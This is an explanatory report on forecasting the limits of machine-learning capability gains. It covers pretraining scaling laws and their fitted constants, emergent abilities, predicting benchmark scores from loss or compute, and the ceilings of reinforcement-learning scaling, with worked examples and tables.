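# Forecasting the limits of capability gains from training and scaling machine learning systems

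## What does it mean for training to reach a limit?

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Over the past fifteen years, developers have trained such programs with ever more data and computation, and the programs can now hold conversations, write software and solve competition mathematics. Researchers who forecast the limits of this growth try to estimate how far more training can improve these systems, where improvement might stop and what would stop it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, companies have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect further gains. The review considers a stall, a slowdown, steady progress and an acceleration all plausible by 2030.

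### How developers train a learned system

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters, numbers that a training procedure adjusts using data. Nearly all leading systems are neural networks, and their parameters are mostly "weights", the strengths of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. The procedure feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the correct one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this step an enormous number of times to reduce the loss, which is the average prediction error. The network learns which features to detect without anyone specifying them. In a network for images, the early layers typically learn to detect edges and the later ones whole objects such as faces.

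Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text one small piece at a time. For example, after "The capital of France is", a good prediction puts most of the probability on "Paris". To predict well across a large part of the internet, a model has to learn grammar, facts and a lot about how arguments work. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

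In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes later, the model attempts a task, people or programs score the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score may reflect which of two answers a human rater preferred, or come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

Both stages use compute, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A finished model also uses compute each time it works on a task. Developers can increase this test-time compute by letting the model reason for longer or make several attempts. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect of longer reasoning with a riddle about something dark in the morning that people first grind and then drown. One model replied at once that it was a sugar cube. Another wrote out its reasoning, considered a pencil and a candle, and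 correctly answered that it was a coffee bean.

"Scaling" means increasing these inputs. For most of the past decade it meant using more parameters, data and compute in pretraining, but developers now also scale RL and test-time compute. Scaling could therefore stop working in pretraining while still working elsewhere. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the estimate Bengio and colleagues use, and the largest runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Better algorithms have meanwhile cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of somewhere between two and six each year. So when a capability (what a system can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions) improves, scale and better methods have usually both contributed.

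### Five things that people call a limit

A training method can have a ceiling, a level that performance cannot exceed under stated conditions, even where the task leaves room for more. For reinforcement learning (RL), *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes progress with sigmoids, S-shaped curves that rise slowly, then fast, then level off. Each curve approaches but does not pass a value called its asymptote, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, defines as the performance ceiling. In one pair of runs, the more efficient recipe makes promising early gains but levels off lower, and the slower recipe eventually overtakes it. More compute would not lift the fast recipe past its ceiling, but changing the recipe would raise the ceiling. Because the asymptote comes from fitting a curve, it is only an estimate of the method's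 ceiling.

Progress can also stop because an input runs out, even though the method still works. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the public internet holds roughly 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality text, and developers already train models on datasets approaching that size. A developer who has used all of it and finds no substitute cannot scale pretraining on text much further, even if more text would still improve the model. Electric power, chips and money can run short too.

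Some tasks limit how well any person or machine can perform. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw, so no amount of training will produce a program that beats perfect play. Chance also limits performance. In the long run, nobody can predict the tosses of a fair coin correctly more than half the time. The error that even the best possible predictor would make, given the information available, is called the irreducible error.

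A limit can also come from the test itself, because a score cannot rise above 100% even if the ability it measures keeps improving. ARC-AGI-1, for example, is a set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) found in *ARC-AGI-2* that people at the higher end of the intelligence distribution could solve over 97% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without much effort. The test therefore could not measure differences among very able people, or among systems that reach their level. Researchers call this benchmark saturation (a benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems).

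Scores on a benchmark can saturate, or level off, even while the models taking it are still improving. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fitted a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and found that it levels off near 95%, with each tenfold increase in compute adding only one or two percentage points at the upper end. But scores on any exam with a maximum mark must level off somewhere, and if some of the answer keys are wrong, even a model that answers every question correctly will score below 100%. The flattening may therefore reflect the limits of the exam more than those of the models, and checking this would require giving the same models a harder exam.

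The last kind of limit is physical. Light takes about a microsecond to travel 300 metres, so a signal can't cross a data centre of that length any faster, whatever the chip design or budget.

Several of these limits would look the same on a chart of capability over time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which supplied the scenarios for the review by Bengio and colleagues, lists several possible causes of a stall, including diminishing returns from larger training runs, restricted access to computing resources, falling investment and a lack of algorithmic breakthroughs. New funding would end a stall caused by falling investment, but it would help much less if the method had reached its ceiling.

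### Ceilings, plateaus and rising costs

A plateau is a flattening in the performance observed so far, whereas a ceiling is a claim about what performance is possible under stated conditions. The history of ARC-AGI-1 shows that performance can plateau far below the highest level possible.

The winner of the first public competition on the test, in 2020, scored 20%. Four years later the best score had reached only 33%, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's competition. Over roughly the same period, developers had scaled up base language models more than 10,000-fold. The report took the small gain in scores as a sign that progress towards general intelligence had stalled. Language models that answered directly did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*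 (2024).

The plateau then ended within months. The winning team in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with methods that adapt to each puzzle at test time. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which relied heavily on test-time reasoning, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of this research, describes five years of incremental progress followed by a six-month breakthrough. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% by July 2026, which is about as high as the test can usefully measure.

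The flat stretch was therefore not a limit of the task or of learned systems in general, but it may have been the limit of one method. ARC Prize thought it was, and argued that no amount of extra compute would have given GPT-4 o3's results. The record fits that view, since a 10,000-fold increase had raised scores so little, but it doesn't quite prove it. Nobody trained a vastly larger model of the old kind to check, and OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not yet separated the effect of that training from other factors.

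Plateaus can also have commercial causes. The OECD compares a stall in AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because of practical limitations. Concorde later carried passengers at more than twice that speed, so the plateau was not the maximum speed aircraft could reach.

Diminishing returns to compute are a separate case, in which performance keeps improving but each improvement takes more compute than the last. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that each was a very noticeable improvement. In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, states the relation more generally: a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under a logarithmic relation,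 each equal gain requires multiplying the resources by the same factor.

Suppose a model's score on a test is 40 + 10 × log<sub>10</sub>(*C*), where *C* is the training compute in arbitrary units, and the developer increases *C* tenfold every year.

| Year | Compute for the run | Score | Points gained over the previous run, per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 1 |
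| 2 | 100 | 60 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 70 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 80 | 0.001 |

The scores form a straight line when plotted against the year, but plotting them against compute shows that each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Optimists and pessimists about scaling are often looking at these two charts of the same data. The assumed pace is plausible, since fivefold annual growth in compute and algorithms that become two to six times as efficient each year together increase effective compute ten- to thirtyfold a year.

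The score rises in a straight line only while compute keeps multiplying. If the developer in the example can afford no more than 10,000 units in year 5, the score stays at 80 and the chart shows a plateau, although another tenfold increase would still have added 10 points. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies this reasoning to the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In its model, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by 45 to 50%. Better efficiency can make up for some of the missing compute, but *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that efficiency must then keep improving, because each improvement supports only one further step of progress.

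A developer may also stop while the gains continue. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as expected from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate performance to model size, data or compute. Bengio and colleagues take this as a hint that technical gains do not always bring proportional economic returns.

### What a forecast of a limit must specify

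Many public statements about limits are too vague for later events to confirm or refute. Yoshua Bengio told *The Guardian* that "there is a clear possibility that we will hit a wall," but added that he thought a stall unlikely (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, summarizes Stanford's hundred-year study of AI as finding that scaling "is hitting limits". Readers can't tell from either phrase which kind of limit is meant, or what result would count against the claim.

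A complete forecast specifies the system, the method, the task, the measure, the date and the probability. A hypothetical example is a 70% probability that, by 31 December 2028, no language model trained only by pretraining and giving one direct answer per puzzle will score above 50% on the hidden puzzles of a named test.

Leaving the method out of a forecast is the most serious omission. Someone who predicted in early 2024 that language models would stay below 50% on ARC-AGI-1 for two more years was wrong by December, when o3 passed that score. o3's result did not contradict the narrower prediction that GPT-4-style models would stay below 50% when they answered directly. The method also has to include a compute allowance, since o3's two scores were almost 12 points apart and the runs differed mainly in how much compute each could use.

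The choice of measure matters nearly as much. In May 2025, one released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder test in the same format, according to Chollet and colleagues. Depending on the test, a forecaster could have judged the same system to be about halfway to solving such tasks or barely able to do them. Fourteen months later, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, so a forecast also needs a date. A claim that no system will *ever* do something has no end date, so one success can refute it but no number of failures can confirm it.

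Some forecasts have the required precision. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would reach 55% accuracy by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. This forecast specifies the task, measure, dates and probability, but it covers any AI model and any method, so it predicts what the whole field will achieve. If models fell short, we could not tell from the result whether pretraining had reached its limit, RL had reached its limit, or the money had run out.

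## How far does more pretraining lower error and raise ability?

A model's pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, text and compute. Researchers can therefore estimate the loss of a large training run from a series of smaller ones, but predicting what the resulting model will be able to do is much harder.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, 50% gives 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. The model's loss is the average over many positions, measured in nats per token.

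Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss followed a power law, so multiplying an input by a fixed factor multiplied the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, as long as nothing else was in short supply. Ten times as much compute, used in the best way, lowered it by about 11%. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference.

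Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that a pure power law can't hold forever, because it would eventually take the loss to almost zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. They also found that two of their formulas would contradict each other at around 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, 10<sup>12</sup> tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. They conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance near that point, but warned that the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

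The contradiction arose because Kaplan's group recommended adding data very slowly. Given ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that this recipe was mistaken. Hoffmann's group trained over 400 models and concluded that model and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and a run stopped halfway through this schedule looks worse than one planned to be short. Kaplan's group had used one schedule for all models, so their short runs looked worse than they needed to. According to Hoffmann's group, this contributed to the conclusion that models should grow faster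 than data. Later studies, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews, point to other causes as well, such as Kaplan's group leaving some parameters out of their count. If data grows as quickly as Hoffmann's group recommend, the conflict between Kaplan's two formulas almost disappears.

Hoffmann's group tested their recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, had used about the same compute on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed it on almost every test. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that it holds under various changes to the analysis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule gives only the lowest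 loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

### What a hundred times more compute buys

Hoffmann's group summarized their results in one formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible error. The term *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> is the penalty for limited model size, since even a perfectly trained network with *N* parameters falls short of an ideal predictor. *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. *A* and *B* set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to completed training runs.

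Hoffmann's unrounded constants are *E* = 1.6934, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.3392, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 406.4 divided by (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>0.3392</sup>, or 0.085. The data penalty is 410.7 divided by (1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>0.2849</sup>, or 0.142. Adding both penalties to *E* gives a loss of 1.921.

If a developer uses ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens, training compute (roughly 6 × *N* × *D*) rises a hundredfold, from about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The two penalties roughly halve, and the loss falls to 1.806.

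The exact numbers depend heavily on the fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart. They fitted the same formula to these points and obtained *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Floor *E* | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
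|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Hoffmann | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.693 | 0.039 | 0.074 | 1.806 |
| Besiroglu | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Besiroglu | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

A hundred times more compute lowers the loss by 0.115 on Hoffmann's constants and by 0.088 on the replication's, or by 6.0% and 4.4%. The two estimates of the floor differ by 0.124, which is more than either of these gains. On Hoffmann's constants, the larger model would even reach a loss of 1.806, below the 1.817 that the replication gives as the minimum for any model of any size. (The larger model would also need 14 trillion tokens, somewhat more than Bengio and colleagues' rough estimate of the high-quality text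 on the public internet.)

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a technical error, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The same error produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected ones imply about 20, which is consistent with the ratio Hoffmann's group used.

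Correcting the error doesn't settle where the floor is. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) used the standard procedure to fit the same formula to four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla reconstruction. They then searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute required to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves. Some of the spread arises because the standard procedure often misses the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

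This happens because the constants can compensate for one another. A lower floor with slowly shrinking penalties gives much the same loss as a higher floor with quickly shrinking ones, until the models become far larger than those in the data. The loss axis in the chart that Besiroglu's group used started at 2.00, which is above both estimates of *E*. There is also no theory that could determine the constants in advance. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason loss follows a power law as still unclear.

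### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

Hoffmann's group call *E* the entropy of natural text, meaning how unpredictable the next token remains to an ideal predictor that knows all the preceding text. Such a predictor would give the correct next token a probability of about 16%, as a geometric average, on the replication's estimate of *E* and about 18% on Hoffmann's. The value depends on the collection of text and on how the developer divides words into tokens, so it isn't a constant of the language.

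Much of this unpredictability is unrelated to ability. Nobody can know whether a stranger's email will begin with "Hi" or "Hello", and this uncertainty adds to *E*. But a model writing an email can use either word, and a model answering a chemistry question can phrase the answer in many ways.

Other parts of a text are difficult to predict without being random. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. Each number determines its factors, so they add nothing to *E*, but a model can only predict them reliably if it can factor large numbers. A model whose loss reached *E* would have to do this and everything else needed to predict its training text. So *E* measures how much of the text is unpredictable, and puts no upper limit on how able a model could become by predicting the rest. Training after pretraining can also raise a model's ability without bringing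 its pretraining loss closer to *E*.

A small fall in the loss can accompany a large gain in skill. Most tokens are either easy, such as the second half of a common phrase, or unpredictable for everyone. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is the answer to a mathematical problem, and that a better model raises its probability of giving the right answer from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss over all tokens falls by only 0.0045, about a twenty-fifth of the fall that Hoffmann's constants predict for a hundredfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues noted that appending random tokens to every passage would raise the loss by a constant amount without making the model worse. They suggested that the loss's distance from its floor would be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in it might bring a significant improvement in quality.

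For two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla, the formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is only 0.03 to 0.05 nats lower, depending on the constants. On a large sample of web pages, Hoffmann's group measured 0.691 bits per byte for Gopher and 0.667 for Chinchilla, an improvement of about 3.5%. Bits per byte measures the same kind of error per byte of text, so that models that split text into different tokens can be compared. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

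The gain on MMLU varied widely by subject. Chinchilla's score rose from 49.4% to 67.2% in conceptual physics, but fell from 37.0% to 32.0% in college mathematics and from 43.0% to 38.6% in econometrics. Some subjects have only about a hundred questions, so a few of these changes may be due to chance. Knowing only that the loss would fall by a few per cent would not have been enough to predict which subjects would improve.

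### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Scores on some tasks stay near zero as models grow and then rise steeply. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported many such cases and called them emergent abilities. If they are common, a forecaster who looks only at small models will see no sign of what larger ones can do.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the suddenness came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it answers correctly about 0.1% of the time. At 70% per token the figure is 2.8%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. The model's accuracy per token improves steadily, but its test score seems to jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, states the general form. The model has an underlying score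 *Z* that changes smoothly with scale, and the test records only how often *Z* exceeds a threshold. That rate can rise sharply when most values of *Z* lie close to the threshold.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, attributes some of the reported sharp transitions to scoring with a pass mark, but not all of them. Researchers have also observed sharp transitions in continuous measures, including the loss on individual examples, and a pass mark can't produce those.

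A model can learn each skill suddenly and still have a smooth loss curve if it learns thousands of skills at different times, because the sudden drops in loss would average out. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports this account with an experiment on attention heads, the parts of a network that determine which earlier words it uses. Intervening on a handful of these heads produced a capability in a model before it would have appeared by itself. Larger models learned such attention patterns sooner on average.

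Forecasting ability on a given task depends heavily on which explanation applies. If a strict pass mark hides steady progress, a finer measure will reveal it early. If the model acquires the skill all at once, there may be little to measure beforehand, and the smooth overall loss won't show when the skill will appear.

### From loss to task scores

Researchers often forecast a model's test score in two stages. They first use a scaling law to predict the planned model's loss. They then fit a curve to the scores and losses of smaller models and read off the score at the predicted loss. Both stages add error. If the score rises steeply as loss falls, predicting a loss of 1.886 instead of 1.806 could change the forecast from a good mark to a failing one.

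The curve that connects loss to score may also shift. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that models with almost the same loss can perform substantially differently on tasks. One reason is the training data, since a model trained mainly on code and one trained mainly on novels can reach the same average loss with different skills. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even if the model's size or design changes. However, developers of leading models constantly change their data.

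Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) are more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined data from two earlier projects and found that most tasks had no predictable scaling law, even when the data for training and for measuring the loss stayed the same. Some scores jumped, some went up and down, and others showed no trend. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, they found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. A task that scaled predictably in one experimental setup could fail to do so in another. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects may share biases, and that their conclusion applies to current practice, which better techniques might improve.

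Two later papers report better techniques. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predict accuracy directly from training compute rather than from loss. They find that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law if the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) covers tests on which small models score almost nothing. When the researchers give the models stronger hints, accuracy rises smoothly, even for models that fail completely without hints. This lets the researchers estimate how far a small model is from success and extrapolate to larger ones.

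These results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski's group hold much of the training recipe fixed, as a company can when it plans its own next model. Lourie's group find that a scaling law found under one set of conditions mostly can't be trusted under another. An outsider forecasting the whole field faces this second problem, because companies change their recipes and seldom publish them.

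### The best scores at a given amount of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast, despite these differences between recipes, what score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. Post-training is all training after pretraining, such as training to follow instructions and reinforcement learning. They collected results for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others, covering releases from 2022 to 2026.

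To measure what is achievable at a given level of compute, Zhang's group estimate the 98th percentile of scores, which only 2% of models at that level exceed. An average would understate what is achievable, because many developers have poor data or methods and most models score well below the best ones. The single highest score would overstate it, because that score rises with the number of attempts and may come from cheating. One model with a billion parameters, whose name includes "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on a reasoning test where the next-best model built on the same base reached 36%.

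They describe this boundary with a sigmoid:

*q*(*z*) = *y*<sub>0</sub> + *H* × σ(*a* + *bz*)

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the pretraining compute, and σ is the standard sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. The score starts near *y*<sub>0</sub> for very small models and levels off at *y*<sub>0</sub> + *H* for very large ones. The constants *a* and *b* determine where the curve rises and how steeply. To place the curve near the top of the data, the fitting procedure penalizes it 49 times as heavily for lying below a model's score as for lying the same distance above.

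To test whether the boundary holds over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. If the boundary is right, 98% of the new models should score at or below it. The actual share differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 points for a more flexible curve and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.

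The 2.2% concerns the share of models below the line, not their distance from it, so it does not mean that the method predicts scores to within 2.2 points. A low figure is also easy to achieve. A line drawn at a perfect score would have every model below it and miss the 98% by only 2 points, but it would be useless to a developer. The paper's other error measure is more informative because it also penalizes a line for lying too high. On that measure, the sigmoid's error was 21% lower than the flat line's. Knowing the compute clearly helps to predict the top scores in the next period, but those scores also depend heavily on other factors.

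The boundary also held up better on some tests than on others.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated boundary at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | From one period to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | Stable |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% | Some drift, mainly early on |
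| MATH Lvl 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Kept rising |

On the four stable tests, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two points of the target. So for about a year, better methods did little to raise the best scores that open models achieved with a given amount of pretraining compute. But in mathematics, new models repeatedly exceeded the boundary. Zhang's group then tested 2,400 more models, released up to March 2026. The old boundary was still above the best results on most tests, but not in mathematics, where scores had risen mainly among models trained with a lot of compute.

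A comparison with base models, which had received no post-training, suggests why. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the boundary for post-trained models, so post-training added little to what they had learned from text. In mathematics and instruction-following, they scored far below it. Base models with more compute also sometimes scored worse than smaller ones, whereas the boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently. Pretraining compute seems to predict how well a model can perform after good post-training better than it predicts how well the base model performs.

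Zhang's group also estimated how the boundary changed for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro boundary can rise for models of a fixed size even if it is stable at fixed compute, because developers now train them on far more text. A recent 13-billion-parameter model may therefore have used many times the compute of an old one. Small models now score close to the maximum on MATH Lvl 5, but larger ones keep a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro. Training on leaked test questions could inflate these scores. A separate check on a newer mathematics competition found no clear sign of this, though it could not rule out a modest effect.

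The main weakness of this evidence is that Zhang's group tested each boundary only within the range of compute used to fit it. They showed that a curve from one year can describe the next year's models of similar compute, but not that it can describe models with ten or a hundred times more. The point at which a sigmoid levels off is especially hard to estimate from data that stop short of it.

### Is predictable loss mistaken for predictable ability?

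Some sceptics argue that people who expect scaling to continue have misread the scaling laws. The laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, but users care far more about whether it can do new things, and the sceptics see no law that governs when new abilities appear. They add that if models can do little beyond the tasks in their training data, progress could stop once the data contains no new tasks, even if the earlier trend shows no sign of it.

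The sceptics are right to distinguish loss from ability. Kaplan and colleagues did so themselves in 2020, when they warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide changes in capability that look qualitative. Lourie's group found no reliable scaling law for most tasks in their data, which suggests that falling loss is weak evidence about any particular skill. The sceptics could also have argued that loss itself becomes hard to predict far beyond the observed range, as *Ambiguous Fits* shows.

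Some measures of ability do follow regular patterns. Krajewski and colleagues found one for accuracy under a fixed training recipe, and Zhang's group found one for the top scores on four tests across many different recipes. These patterns cover particular tests, and nobody has shown that they extend to abilities that no model yet has. Within those limits, they give developers some reason to expect that more pretraining compute will raise scores on tests of knowledge.

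Some of the failed predictions were also too pessimistic. In mathematics, where the boundary moved most, models did better than the researchers had expected from their pretraining compute. The 2024 boundary was not the limit for a given amount of pretraining, because developers kept finding better ways to train models after pretraining.

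## How much can reinforcement learning and longer thinking add?

Developers have sharply increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning (RL), one of the main forms of training after pretraining. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, RL compute rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. Developers also let models think for longer and run many copies of a model on the same problem. The gains from all three methods tend to shrink as compute grows, but researchers disagree about how fast.

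### The curve that RL follows

The paper measures progress by the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that succeed. It relates the pass rate *R* to the RL compute *C* with this formula:

*R* = *R*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

*R*<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate before RL, and *A* is the asymptote, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. The exponent *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

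Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.2 and has an asymptote of 0.6, with *B* = 1. It can gain at most 0.4. When *C* equals *C*<sub>mid</sub>, the model has made half of that gain, and its pass rate is 0.4. At nine times *C*<sub>mid</sub> it has made 90% of the gain, and at 99 times *C*<sub>mid</sub> it has made 99%.

| RL compute | Pass rate if *B* = 1 | Pass rate if *B* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
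| One ninth of *C*<sub>mid</sub> | 0.240 | 0.205 |
| *C*<sub>mid</sub> | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 9 × *C*<sub>mid</sub> | 0.560 | 0.595 |
| 99 × *C*<sub>mid</sub> | 0.596 | 0.600 |

With *B* = 1, an elevenfold increase in compute, from 9 to 99 times the midpoint, adds 3.6 percentage points. All further compute could add only 0.4 points more. A larger *B* concentrates more of the gain around the midpoint, so the model gets close to its ceiling with less compute, but it doesn't change the ceiling.

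Testing this formula took the researchers more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). Most experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. The researchers kept 1,000 of the problems out of training, and the model attempted each of those 16 times after every 100 training steps.

In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, the curve was fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000. When one recipe was repeated three times, the estimates of *A* varied by about 0.02 in either direction.

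This is good evidence that a developer can predict the second half of a stable RL run from the first half. But the predictions extended to only two to three times the compute covered by the fitted data. Some recipes also became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a developer can't predict from a smooth curve. The formula also assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. Using more compute in these experiments meant going through the same problems again, so *A* estimates the ceiling the model can reach by training on those problems. Training on harder or more varied problems might lead to a different ceiling.

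### Which changes raise the ceiling?

The researchers began with a basic recipe and changed one part of it at a time. The most surprising result was that using more precise numbers in the model's last layer alone raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61. During RL, one program generates the model's answers and another updates its weights, and rounding makes the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The more precise numbers reduce this mismatch. Numerical error had therefore made the limit of RL on these problems look lower than it was.

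Changing the loss function, which determines how the scores of the attempts change the weights, also raised the ceiling by a large margin, as did using a larger model. The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. Larger batches, in which the model attempts more problems before each update, had the same effect.

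Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model reached its ceiling, *A*. Letting the chips that generate answers keep working while others update the model cut idle time and made training much more efficient, but it hardly changed *A*. Different ways of rescaling the scores before each update made little difference to efficiency or *A*.

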